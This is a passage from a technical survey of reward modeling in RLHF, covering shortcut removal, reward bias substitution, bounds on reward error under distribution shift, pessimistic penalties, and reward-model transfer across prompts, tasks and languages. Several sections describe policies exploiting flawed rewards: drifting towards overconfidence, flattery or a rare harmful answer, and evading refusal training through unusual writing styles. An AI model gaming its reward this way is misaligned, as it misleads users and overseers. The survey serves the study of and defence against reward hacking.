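*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), tries to remove shortcuts without specifying what they are. The method splits the reward model's internal representation into one part for the causes of preference and another for irrelevant attributes, and calculates the reward only from the causal part. A compression term limits how much information the causal part can hold. Another network is trained to predict the labels from the irrelevant part, and training adjusts the representation to make that network fail. Another term requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

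On the dialogue data, Yang and colleagues' reward model reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On unfamiliar dialogue benchmarks, it reached 62.3%, compared with 59.7%. Policies tuned with it solved 74.0% of mathematics problems from the familiar test sets, compared with 67.8% for those tuned with the standard model. Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. On test data where the phrase was equally common in both, the standard model was 11.4 points less accurate than when trained on clean data, while their model was 1.7 points less accurate.

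Training removes anything that predicts preferences from the irrelevant part, including shortcuts, so the loss cannot guarantee that the part labelled causal is free of them. Compression may explain much of the benefit, since a reward model with the compression term but without the split lost only 4.0 points in the planted-phrase test. However, tuning with that model gave much worse mathematics results than no tuning (48.0% against 66.9%), so compression alone is not a safe substitute. The full method adds four loss terms whose weights developers have to choose, and it scored below the standard reward model on the harder MATH comparisons (58.4% against 60.2%).

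### Why removing one shortcut can strengthen another

In the length-penalty experiment, the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its TriviaQA accuracy fell. Its confidence also became less informative, as the probability that a correct answer carried higher stated confidence than a wrong one dropped from 0.72 to 0.65. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one feature shifts optimisation to others correlated with it.

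A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the reference model's responses, each with variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If the reward gives c₁ per unit of length and c₂ per unit of confidence, the exact solution for the tuned policy moves their averages by

length: (c₁ + ρc₂)/β    confidence: (ρc₁ + c₂)/β

Longer answers often contain more hedging, so let ρ = −0.5. With c₁ = c₂ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, tuning raises both length and confidence by 1 standard deviation. If the length bonus is removed, so that c₁ = 0, length falls to 1 standard deviation below the reference model's average and confidence rises to 2 above it. Confidence rises even though its reward hasn't changed, because the length bonus no longer favours longer answers, which tend to hedge more.

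Substitution therefore requires at least two shortcuts in the reward that are correlated across the responses the policy can produce. If ρ were zero in the example, removing the length bonus would not change confidence. Substitution is hard to avoid because surface features usually contain some information about quality, which is how they entered the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policies tuned before and after it:

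| True reward of the tuned policy | Other shortcut features stay the same | Another shortcut feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The classification counts any change in another shortcut, including a decrease, so "contaminated success" can describe a repair that happened to reduce two biases.

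They prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The proof produces all four outcomes by changing only the reference model, with the reward model, the repair and the test data held fixed. In the normal example, this is possible because the outcome depends on ρ in the reference model's responses, which can differ from ρ in the test data. Measuring the true reward and the other shortcut features on the tuned policies does distinguish between the outcomes.

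The evidence that substitution happens in practice is still limited. The tuning experiment used only one policy and one reward model. The rise in confidence was small compared with the fall in accuracy, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Shorter answers may have been less accurate because they left out useful reasoning, in which case overconfidence would be a side effect rather than the cause.

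Response length can correlate with agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. Responses that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could also favour flattery.

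Most published evaluations would miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing bias. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when the researchers retested the methods. Another 12 reported that the tuned policy improved but did not track enough other shortcuts to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's true reward changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each repair with best-of-n sampling or a short tuning run on at least two different reference models. They also recommend reporting length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, though optimisation could still shift to a feature that nobody measured.

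## How reward error grows when prompts and responses change: the theoretical bounds

A reward model that overrates long or flattering answers does little harm while the policy rarely gives them. Tuning makes such answers more common, and users may send prompts unlike those in the labelled data. The results below bound how much true reward can be lost through these changes, given how accurate the reward model was on its training data.

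### The reward-shift bound

Tang and colleagues compare two versions of the tuning objective for the same policy π, one using the learned reward r̂ and one using the true reward r. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. They bound the difference between the two objectives in three steps.

1. Both objectives contain the same KL penalty, so it cancels. What remains is the reward error e = r̂ − r, averaged over the prompts and responses that occur in use:

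   J_learned(π) − J_true(π) = E_use[e]

2. Let w be the probability of a prompt and response in use, divided by their probability in the labelled data. Weighting by w turns an average over use into an average over the labelled data:

   E_use[e] = E_label[w · e]

3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two root mean squares:

   |J_learned(π) − J_true(π)| ≤ √E_label[w²] · √E_label[e²]

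The first factor is the coverage coefficient, C. It equals 1 when the prompts and responses in use have the same distribution as the labelled data, and it grows as the two distributions diverge. The second factor is the reward model's root mean squared error on the distribution the labelled data came from.

The two sides are equal only if the error is proportional to w, meaning the policy has moved towards each response in exact proportion to how overrated it is. If the errors are unrelated to where the policy moves, they largely cancel and the true gap is much smaller than the bound. Tuning does favour overrated responses, so real cases lie between these two extremes.

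### A prompt factor times a policy factor

The ratio w is itself a product of two ratios, one for the prompt and one for the response given that prompt. Tang and colleagues define the prompt factor as the root mean square of the first ratio over the labelled prompts. For the policy factor, they calculate the root mean square of the second ratio separately for each prompt and take the largest value. Replacing every prompt's value with the largest can only increase the total, so

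C ≤ C_prompt · C_policy

Suppose users send only a quarter of the kinds of prompt that annotators saw, in the same proportions as before. The prompt ratio is then 4 for that quarter and 0 for the rest, which gives a prompt factor of √(0.25 × 16) = 2. If the policy also keeps to responses that made up a ninth of the labelled distribution, the policy factor is √(81/9) = 3. With a root mean squared error of 0.1, the learned objective can differ from the true one by at most

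2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6

A policy that appears to earn 0.9 might therefore really earn 0.3.

The policy factor is closely related to the KL divergence. In the earlier two-response example, where the reference model gave the better-scoring response 20% of the time, the factor is 1.12 after tuning with β = 1 and 2.24 with β = 0.1. Whenever the labelled responses came from the reference model and the prompts haven't changed, C is at least exp(KL/2). For a policy 4.6 nats from the reference model, C is at least about 10. With an error of 0.1, the bound is at least about 1, which excludes no value on a scale from 0 to 1.

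Tang and colleagues add two error terms for the way developers estimate the objective in practice:

- **Sampling error** arises because developers average over n prompts with K responses each. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most (1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nK)), where τ is the clipping threshold explained below. For 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.044.
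- **KL clipping error** arises because developers often limit log(π/π_ref) to the range from −τ to τ, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the KL estimate. The error is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes, and more data does not reduce it.

A lower τ reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. In the example, their sum is smallest when τ clips about 4.4% of responses. Sampling more responses does not reduce the 0.6 from reward shift. To reduce that error, developers need a more accurate reward model or labels on data closer to what the policy produces.

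### Low error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is the gap between its true reward and the best possible, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible. Regret therefore ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

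Their positive result is that a low enough error does guarantee low regret, provided that the labelled distribution gives every prompt and response some probability. With a regularisation penalty, a low enough error guarantees that the tuned policy has less regret than the reference model, unless the reference model was already optimal for the penalised objective. For a single prompt and no penalty, regret stays below L if

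mean error < L · p_min / √2

where the mean error is a fraction of the range of true rewards and p_min is the probability of the rarest response. With several prompts, p_min refers to the rarest combination of prompt and response, and the right-hand side gains a factor of at most 1: the gap in average true reward between the best and worst policies, divided by the range of true rewards. This factor is small when rewards differ much more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. Fluri and colleagues show that no condition of this form can be weaker by more than a factor of √2. With about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens, the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470, so no reward model could meet the condition.

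The negative result starts from a fixed error target. If the responses a bad policy uses have a total probability below that target under the labelled distribution, a reward model can meet the target and still make the bad policy look best.

Take one prompt with 1,000 equally likely responses. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 0.5. The other is harmful and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The mean error is 1/1,000 = 0.001, or 0.002 as a fraction of the range of true rewards. A policy that always picks the highest-scoring response gives the harmful one every time, so its regret is 0.5, or 1 as a fraction of that range. The reward-shift bound is also exact here. The root mean squared error is √0.001 ≈ 0.032 and the coverage coefficient is √1,000 ≈ 32, so the bound is 1, which equals the difference between the policy's learned and true rewards.

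Always choosing that response costs ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of KL divergence. Whether the KL penalty prevents the failure depends on β:

| β | Probability of the harmful response, which equals the regret | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 95.7% | 6.43 |

A strong penalty works here because the reward model overrates the response by only 1 point. If it scored the response 2, the mean error would still be only 0.002, but the policy tuned with β = 0.1 would choose the response 99.97% of the time. Choosing a rarer response incurs a larger KL penalty, so to make a response of probability p dominate, a reward model has to overrate it by an amount that grows like β ln(1/p). The contribution to the mean error is p times that amount, which shrinks towards zero as p does. Fluri and colleagues prove a version of this for RLHF with Bradley–Terry preferences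 and a KL penalty. It applies whenever each prompt has a bad response that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give.

Limiting learned scores to between 0 and 1 prevents tuning from multiplying a response's probability by more than exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that started at one in a million could reach only 2.2%. But a class of harmful responses can be far more common than any single response in it, so this limit may not keep the class rare.

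In a summary of the work posted on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be very rare in the training data. If there are 1,000 styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 0.1% or less of the data, because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. Then no choice of labelled data is safe for an error target of 0.001.

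These are worst-case results. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution unsafe if even one reward function with a low error leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that function. If a real reward model overrated one response in 1,000, it would probably do so because the response shared features with highly rated ones, rather than at random, and the theorems don't estimate how often that happens. They also point out that deep learning usually does better than worst-case theory predicts.

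### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

The reward-shift bound concerns a single policy, but developers want to know how the tuned policy π̂ compares with the best one, π_best. Applying the bound to both policies gives

J_true(π_best) − J_true(π̂) ≤ (C(π_best) + C(π̂)) · root mean squared error

because π̂ has the highest learned objective. The data may cover the best policy well, but tuning can end up at any policy, including one that the data barely cover. C(π̂) is then large. Pessimism tries to remove this second term by lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses, so that tuning has no reason to seek them out.

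Suppose annotators compare response A with response B 1,000 times and response C with B once. A is truly 1 point better than B, and C is 1 point worse than B. C still has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives C the highest score the model allows, and a policy that picks the top-scoring response loses 2 points by choosing C over A. The average loss is 0.54 points, and more comparisons of A with B won't reduce it. A pessimistic method scores each response at the low end of its plausible range. A's range is narrow, while one win doesn't rule out that C is much worse than B, so the method chooses A.

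Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, develop this for reward models that calculate a weighted sum of fixed features. They subtract from a policy's estimated reward a penalty of

c · √(dᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d)

Here d is the difference between the policy's average features and those of a familiar reference response. The matrix Σ records how the two responses in each labelled comparison differed, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The penalty is small if annotators saw many comparisons that varied in the direction of d. In the earlier example where the preferred answer was always both more polite and more accurate, the penalty would be large for choosing a polite answer with mistakes over a blunt correct one. If every response has its own score, Σ describes the comparison graph, and the penalty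 (with λ near zero) is proportional to the square root of the effective resistance between the response and the reference.

The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best policy's features. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses where the policy based on the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it uses. Their policies always choose the top-scoring response, with no KL penalty, and they suggest that the penalty used for InstructGPT serves a similar purpose to pessimism.

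Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. They add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which depends on the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses. When the labelled responses come from the reference model and the prompts stay the same, this average is the square of the coverage coefficient, so the penalty directly measures how unreliable the reward has become.

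The two penalties differ most for rare responses. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL penalty allows tuning to multiply a response's probability by up to exp(R/β). With the χ² term added, the limit is of order 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11. The lower limit restricts how much tuning can raise the probability of a rare response that really is excellent, though developers can choose a smaller β to compensate.

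In direct preference optimisation, the change takes one line of code. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy competes with any policy the labelled data cover well, and they conclude that some overoptimisation comes from the algorithm rather than a lack of data. Their bound contains a factor of exp(2R), which they consider unavoidable under the Bradley–Terry model. The ideal β depends on quantities that developers don't know.

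*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that RLHF can be efficient without explicit pessimism. Tuning directly on the estimated reward achieves a loss of ε with a number of comparisons that grows only as 1/ε. But the loss here is measured on the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy can't move too far from the reference model. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), non-pessimistic methods get this rate only if the data are assumed to cover every policy or the bound includes a factor exponential in 1/β. A factor of e^(1/β), for example, is about 3 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

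Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that this failure can occur when β is small. In a task with total reward up to about H and n observations from the reference model, the ordinary estimate can lose a constant fraction of H if β is below roughly H/log n and there are many rarely seen actions. The pessimistic estimate avoids this failure. The KL penalty helps explain the threshold, since switching to an action that the reference model takes once in n tries adds a penalty of about β log n. When this penalty is below H, a lucky observation can be enough to justify the switch. Liu's learner observes rewards directly, so the result does not include the extra uncertainty of inferring them from comparisons.

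### Stability of the tuned policy

Even with a perfect reward, a policy tuned on a limited set of prompts might do worse on new ones. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds this drop in performance using algorithmic stability. A training method is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's objective on any prompt. When a method is stable, performance on the training prompts is a good estimate of performance on new prompts from the same source.

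Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the learner can observe it. The policy has the same form as the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with adjustable weights θ in place of the true weights θ*. The gradient of the training objective is then

V(θ) · (θ* − θ)

where V measures how much the features vary among the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. If they vary in every direction, the gradient is zero only at θ = θ*, so training recovers the true weights exactly once there are enough prompts. If they don't, training can stop at weights that are wrong in the directions that never varied.

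To handle the second case, Li and colleagues assume feature coverage, which means that the part of any response's features lying outside the directions seen in training must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. Then both the instability and the total loss compared with the best policy shrink as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts would roughly halve the bound. The number of features doesn't appear in the rate, but the constant becomes large if the features vary only slightly in some of the covered directions, which can happen when a policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

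The rate also applies to gradient-based training that runs for long enough. The proof requires about n² steps with full gradients and about n⁴ with one prompt at a time. For the 31,000 prompts used to tune InstructGPT, that is about 10⁹ and 10¹⁸ steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why much shorter training works. Li and colleagues confirmed the predicted trends in small simulations with 24 and 32 features.

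These bounds apply to policy learning, not preference learning, because the learner has access to the true reward. If developers use a learned reward that meets the same assumptions, stability implies that the policy will score about as well under that reward on new prompts as on old ones. Any errors in the reward would carry over just as reliably. Relating the learned reward to the true one would still require the reward-shift bound.

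### What each result assumes about similarity

A developer with labels only for English prompts may want to know how well the reward model will perform on French ones. The theoretical results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how labelled cases relate to new ones.

| Result | What connects labelled cases to new ones | Consequence for a kind of prompt that nobody labelled |
|---|---|---|
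| Tang and colleagues | Shared probability | The bound is infinite |
| Fluri and colleagues | Shared probability | Low error on the labelled data guarantees nothing |
| Huang and colleagues | Shared probability of responses, with the same source of prompts | The theory does not apply |
| Zhu and colleagues | One set of weights on fixed features | The bound is finite if the labelled comparisons varied in the relevant features |
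| Li and colleagues | One set of weights on fixed features | The coverage assumption rules out large unfamiliar features |

The density ratio w ignores similarity between prompts, so it doesn't distinguish a French translation of a labelled prompt from random characters. If French prompts had probability zero in the labelled data, w is infinite for them and so is the bound. Yet in LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment, accuracy fell by only 2 points when the prompts changed language. An infinite bound therefore results from a lack of assumptions and isn't evidence that the reward model will fail.

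Feature-based theories can explain such transfer because a French answer and its English original may have similar representations. However, these theories assume that the features capture everything relevant to the true reward. If the base model doesn't represent the difference between correct code and code with a subtle bug, the reward will be wrong even if the labelled data cover every feature. Both theories also assume that the features are fixed, although training normally changes them. Inference distance, from the theory of Qiu and colleagues, allows more general similarities but requires knowing which responses the model treats as alike.

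Even with good features, the data's coverage limits what can be learned from labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) notes that if the available data never vary in a direction that the best policy uses, no strategy for choosing what to label can recover that direction.

### Which terms developers can measure

Developers can calculate the sampling error directly and estimate the clipping error from the policy's responses. The other terms are harder.

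Sorting prompts into categories gives a lower bound on the prompt factor. If coding questions make up 10% of labelled prompts and 40% of prompts in use, the factor is at least √(0.4²/0.1 + 0.6²/0.9) ≈ 1.4. Differences within the categories can only raise the factor, and a category that appears in use but not in the labelled data makes it infinite.

The policy factor can be calculated in principle, because language models assign a probability to every response, but rare responses can dominate the average of π/π_ref. If the policy gives a certain response once in 1,000 tries and the reference model is e²⁰ times less likely to give it, that response alone adds about 485,000 to the average. A sample of a few hundred responses would probably miss it. The KL divergence is easier to estimate and gives a lower limit of exp(KL/2) for the policy factor. Both calculations require knowing which models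 wrote the labelled responses and access to those models' probabilities.

The main obstacle is the root mean squared reward error, which typically can't be determined from preference labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Pairwise accuracy can't replace it, because a reward model can order most pairs correctly and still give a few responses far too high a reward. The error in the bound also includes harmless prompt offsets. Researchers can measure the error in experiments with a gold reward, such as those of Gao and colleagues.

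Zhu and colleagues' penalty is easier to use. With the reward model's final-layer representations as features, developers can calculate Σ from the labelled comparisons and rank new responses by unfamiliarity, without knowing any true rewards. To turn that ranking into a guaranteed limit on the error, they also need the constant c, which depends on how large the true reward weights can be.

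## Transfer to new prompts, tasks and languages

The prompt factor in the coverage bound grows as the prompts in use diverge from the labelled ones, but it doesn't show how the scores go wrong. A reward model's scores may depend too little on the prompt. The model may take the prompt into account but be unable to score answers accurately on an unfamiliar subject. Or its scores may have different zero points for different prompts.

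The damage from poor transfer depends on how developers use the reward model's scores. Best-of-n sampling and policy tuning compare responses to the same prompt. Data filtering also compares responses to different prompts, because developers score responses to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training examples.

| Failure | Effect on best-of-n | Effect on policy tuning | Effect on data filtering |
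|---|---|---|---|
| The score barely depends on the prompt | Picks a generally attractive response when the prompt calls for something else | Moves the policy towards one style for every prompt | Keeps attractive responses that don't fit their prompts |
| The reward model misjudges an unfamiliar subject | Picks worse responses on that subject | Makes such responses more common | Keeps poor examples on that subject |
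| Scores for different prompts have different zero points | None | None on the best policy, though training can become noisier | Keeps too many responses to some prompts and too few to others |

### Scores that barely depend on the prompt

A reward model's training loss falls as the gap between its rewards for the preferred and rejected responses widens. Most response pairs appear under only one prompt, so the model can widen the gaps by learning which response looks better regardless of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested for this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3. When they replaced the prompts in its training comparisons with others from the same dataset, the reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

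This result suggests that the reward model in the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues may look robust to changes in the prompt because it hardly uses the prompt. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by only 2 points. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts had become completely random.

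Mao and colleagues split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both:

r(x, y) = r_free(y) + r_related(x, y)

For two responses, the prompt-free gap d is the preference the reward model would have without knowing the prompt. The prompt-related gap is whatever the prompt adds. To separate them, Mao and colleagues require that the prompt-related part favours neither response on average, so d solves

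E[σ(Δr(x) − d)] = ½

Here Δr(x) is the reward gap under prompt x, and the average is over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these two responses. The left side falls steadily as d rises, so a binary search finds d without a second model. Mao and colleagues derive the rule from information theory by requiring that the preferences implied by the prompt-related part carry as much information as possible while sharing none with the prompt-free preferences.

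Suppose a long answer and a short answer could each have come from either of two equally likely prompts, one asking for a full explanation and the other for a brief reply. If the reward model scores the long answer 3 points higher than the short one under the first prompt and 1 point lower under the second, the prompt-free gap is the average, 1 point, and the prompt shifts it by 2 points in either direction. If the long answer instead scores 3 points higher under the first prompt and 2.6 points higher under the second, the prompt-free gap is 2.8 points and the prompt shifts it by only 0.2.

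The result depends heavily on the weights. If only one prompt could plausibly have led to the two responses, the average covers only that prompt and d equals the whole gap, even if the reward model's scores depend strongly on the prompt. The split is therefore most informative for responses that could answer many prompts.

Mao and colleagues use d to decide which comparisons to train on. At each step, they calculate d for every comparison in a batch by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. They train the reward model on the comparisons with small values and return the rest to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. A large d means that the reward model already favours the right response whatever the prompt, so more training would mostly strengthen that general preference. When d is negative, the general preference is wrong for this prompt, and training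 either weakens it or teaches the reward model to use the prompt.

They tested the method on two altered versions of the SHP dataset and on a general collection of comparisons. In one altered version, annotators had preferred the longer response in 80% of pairs. For the other, they added copies of comparisons with the labels swapped. The prompt in each copy also asked for a response as long or as short as possible, whichever made the swapped label correct. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench.

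| Training data | Base model | Ordinary training | Training guided by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, mostly longer responses preferred | Llama 3.2 1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| SHP with swapped copies | Llama 3.2 1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 general comparisons | Llama 3 8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 general comparisons | Mistral 7B | 66% | 75% |

Without the swapped copies, ordinary training reached 52.0%, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss the copies had caused. When reward models picked the best of 32 responses, the method also raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 44.7%.

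Higher benchmark accuracy doesn't prove that the reward models made more use of the prompt, since a weaker length bias could also explain it. The split between prompt and response is an approximation, because their contributions may not simply add together. Mao and colleagues therefore use it to choose training data rather than as a score.

### One question, four styles of answer

A more direct test keeps the responses the same and changes the prompt so that a different response fits best. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes it the best choice, and Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and the matching response is two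 formal sentences. Another asks how to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop, and the matching response is long and chatty.

A scorer that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order. If it put A above B, it would be right for A's prompts and wrong for B's, which gives exactly 50% pairwise accuracy. Its top-ranked response would be the best choice for 25% of prompts. Random guessing gives the same two figures, but this scorer would also be consistent across paraphrases.

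| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank the four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rate each one | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Pairwise accuracy ranged from 30.0% to 70.0% across the 24 scorers. The three below 50% were all language models that rated responses from 1 to 10. Ties are likely on that scale, and RMGAP counts a tie as an error. One dedicated reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored at chance on both accuracy measures. A model would match the top score of 70% if it followed the prompt perfectly in 40% of comparisons and ignored it in the rest.

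Language models generated both the prompts and the responses, so some errors may come from sets in which the intended match between prompt and response is unclear. RMGAP also varies only style, so a reward model could do badly on it and still detect when a response answers the wrong question.

### New subjects and harder problems

In *Generalization Analogies*, an early set of controlled tests, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of task and tested them on another, across 69 such shifts. LLaMA-30B, trained to compare answers to Python programming tasks, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. Most of these tests changed prompts and responses together, so they don't isolate the effect of either.

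The same reward models failed on prompts designed to reveal what they had learned. In one simplified example, the user asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that answering in capitals would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions, the reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher on such prompts. They also scored correct answers higher when the user explicitly asked for wrong ones.

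Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model's choices with those of a rule that needs no preference training and picks the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability. Across all the shifts, the reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but chose the right response on only 66%. Much of the successful transfer may therefore come from the base model, since good answers to familiar kinds of questions resemble ordinary internet text. Larger models transferred better between ordinary tasks, but on average they did no better on the tests built to expose failures.

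Later work on difficulty is less encouraging than the puzzle result. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided several benchmarks into ten levels and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one level at a time. A model trained on the easiest level of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, did well on neighbouring levels but much worse from the middle level upwards. These models were answering questions, not judging answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models.

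Reward models can transfer poorly even between datasets meant to capture the same value. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one helpfulness or harmlessness dataset and tested them on others in the same category. They first trained a small model on the original labels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the small model's labels. In one case, the larger model beat the small one by 1.48 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which both had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset.

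Le and colleagues suspected that training was replacing broadly useful representations with ones specific to the dataset. They added a penalty on the distance between the reward model's internal representations and those of its base model. With training on UltraFeedback, the penalty raised the reward model's advantage over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. It didn't always help. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on the Anthropic data. The penalty may also preserve unwanted values from the base model, as regularised training may have done in the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models described earlier.

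Training a reward model on several domains doesn't guarantee transfer to another. *RM-OPD* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their judgements as text. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of three domains slightly lowered accuracy on a chat benchmark, from 59.4% to 58.1%. Training a specialist for each domain and then combining their abilities in a single model raised it to 61.0%.

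A scorer can transfer to new models but not to new tasks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a scorer to predict whether an AI agent's run at a task would succeed. For agents built on a model not seen in training, the probability that a successful run scored above a failed one was 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two, close to the 0.86 for models seen in training. On benchmarks not seen in training, the scorer did no better than the same network before training.

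LeVine and colleagues had found the opposite, that changes to the responses did more harm than changes to the prompts. The two results are compatible because the effect of a prompt shift depends on whether it changes what counts as a good answer. A translated Reddit post still needs the same kind of summary, while a new agent benchmark can require different skills.

### Other languages

Transfer between languages is the clearest success, because a good summary usually remains good in translation. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human judgements in one language and used them to improve policies in another. They used best-of-n and reinforcement learning for summaries in six languages, and best-of-n alone for dialogue in three. For the most successful language pairs, human judges preferred the improved model to its starting point in over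 70% of cases.

An alternative to reusing a reward model in a new language is to machine-translate its training data and train a new reward model on the result. Across the 30 language pairs in the summarisation task, best-of-n with the original reward model won 58.8% of comparisons with the starting model, and best-of-n with the reward model trained on translated data won 57.5%. PaLM 2 judged both sets of comparisons.

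A reward model trained in a different language from the policy's sometimes gave better results than one trained in the same language. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model can learn to give higher scores to particular words, which a policy writing in another language rarely produces and so can't exploit. There is weak support for this idea, since word counts alone explained slightly more of the variation in scores when reward models scored text in the language they were trained on (65%, against 63% in other languages). If the idea is right, using a reward model from another language slightly limits how far a policy can exploit such shortcuts.

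Wu and colleagues studied languages with plenty of pretraining text, and expected weaker transfer for tasks that depend on culture. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on such languages were often unreliable in Indic languages with much less text. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models as judges, found that training in English, Spanish or Basque helped in the other two languages, but less than training in the test language. Training in all three together raised the judge's correlation score by 4.2 points in Basque and lowered it by 4.7 points in English.

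According to *CroCo* (2026), a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, outperforms the original baselines on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench's comparisons into more than 20 languages. The benchmark measures only whether a reward model correctly ranks two responses to the same prompt.

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that four reward models and four prompted judges gave to the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. On average, the reward models scored English lowest, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.81). Scores were higher when the base model was less certain about the text, but differences between languages remained after the researchers accounted for this.

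These differences matter when developers accept every response above a fixed score. On safety prompts, a Llama-based Skywork model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but a single threshold for all languages accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Separate thresholds for each language would help, but they depend on software identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and acceptance rose from the intended 50% to 75%.

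If every response to a prompt is in the same language, any extra points for that language are a prompt offset: they raise every score equally and can't affect best-of-n. If a policy can choose its language, the extra points contribute to the score difference between responses in different languages. Zhou and colleagues warn that tuning could then reward a policy for switching languages, though they did not tune one.

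### What sets the zero point

Because a prompt offset leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, training on comparisons cannot fix the zero point for each prompt. Training on numerical ratings can. Let e_j be the reward minus the human rating for response j to one prompt. The average squared error over that prompt's n responses splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ e_j² = (1/n) Σ (e_j − ē)² + ē²

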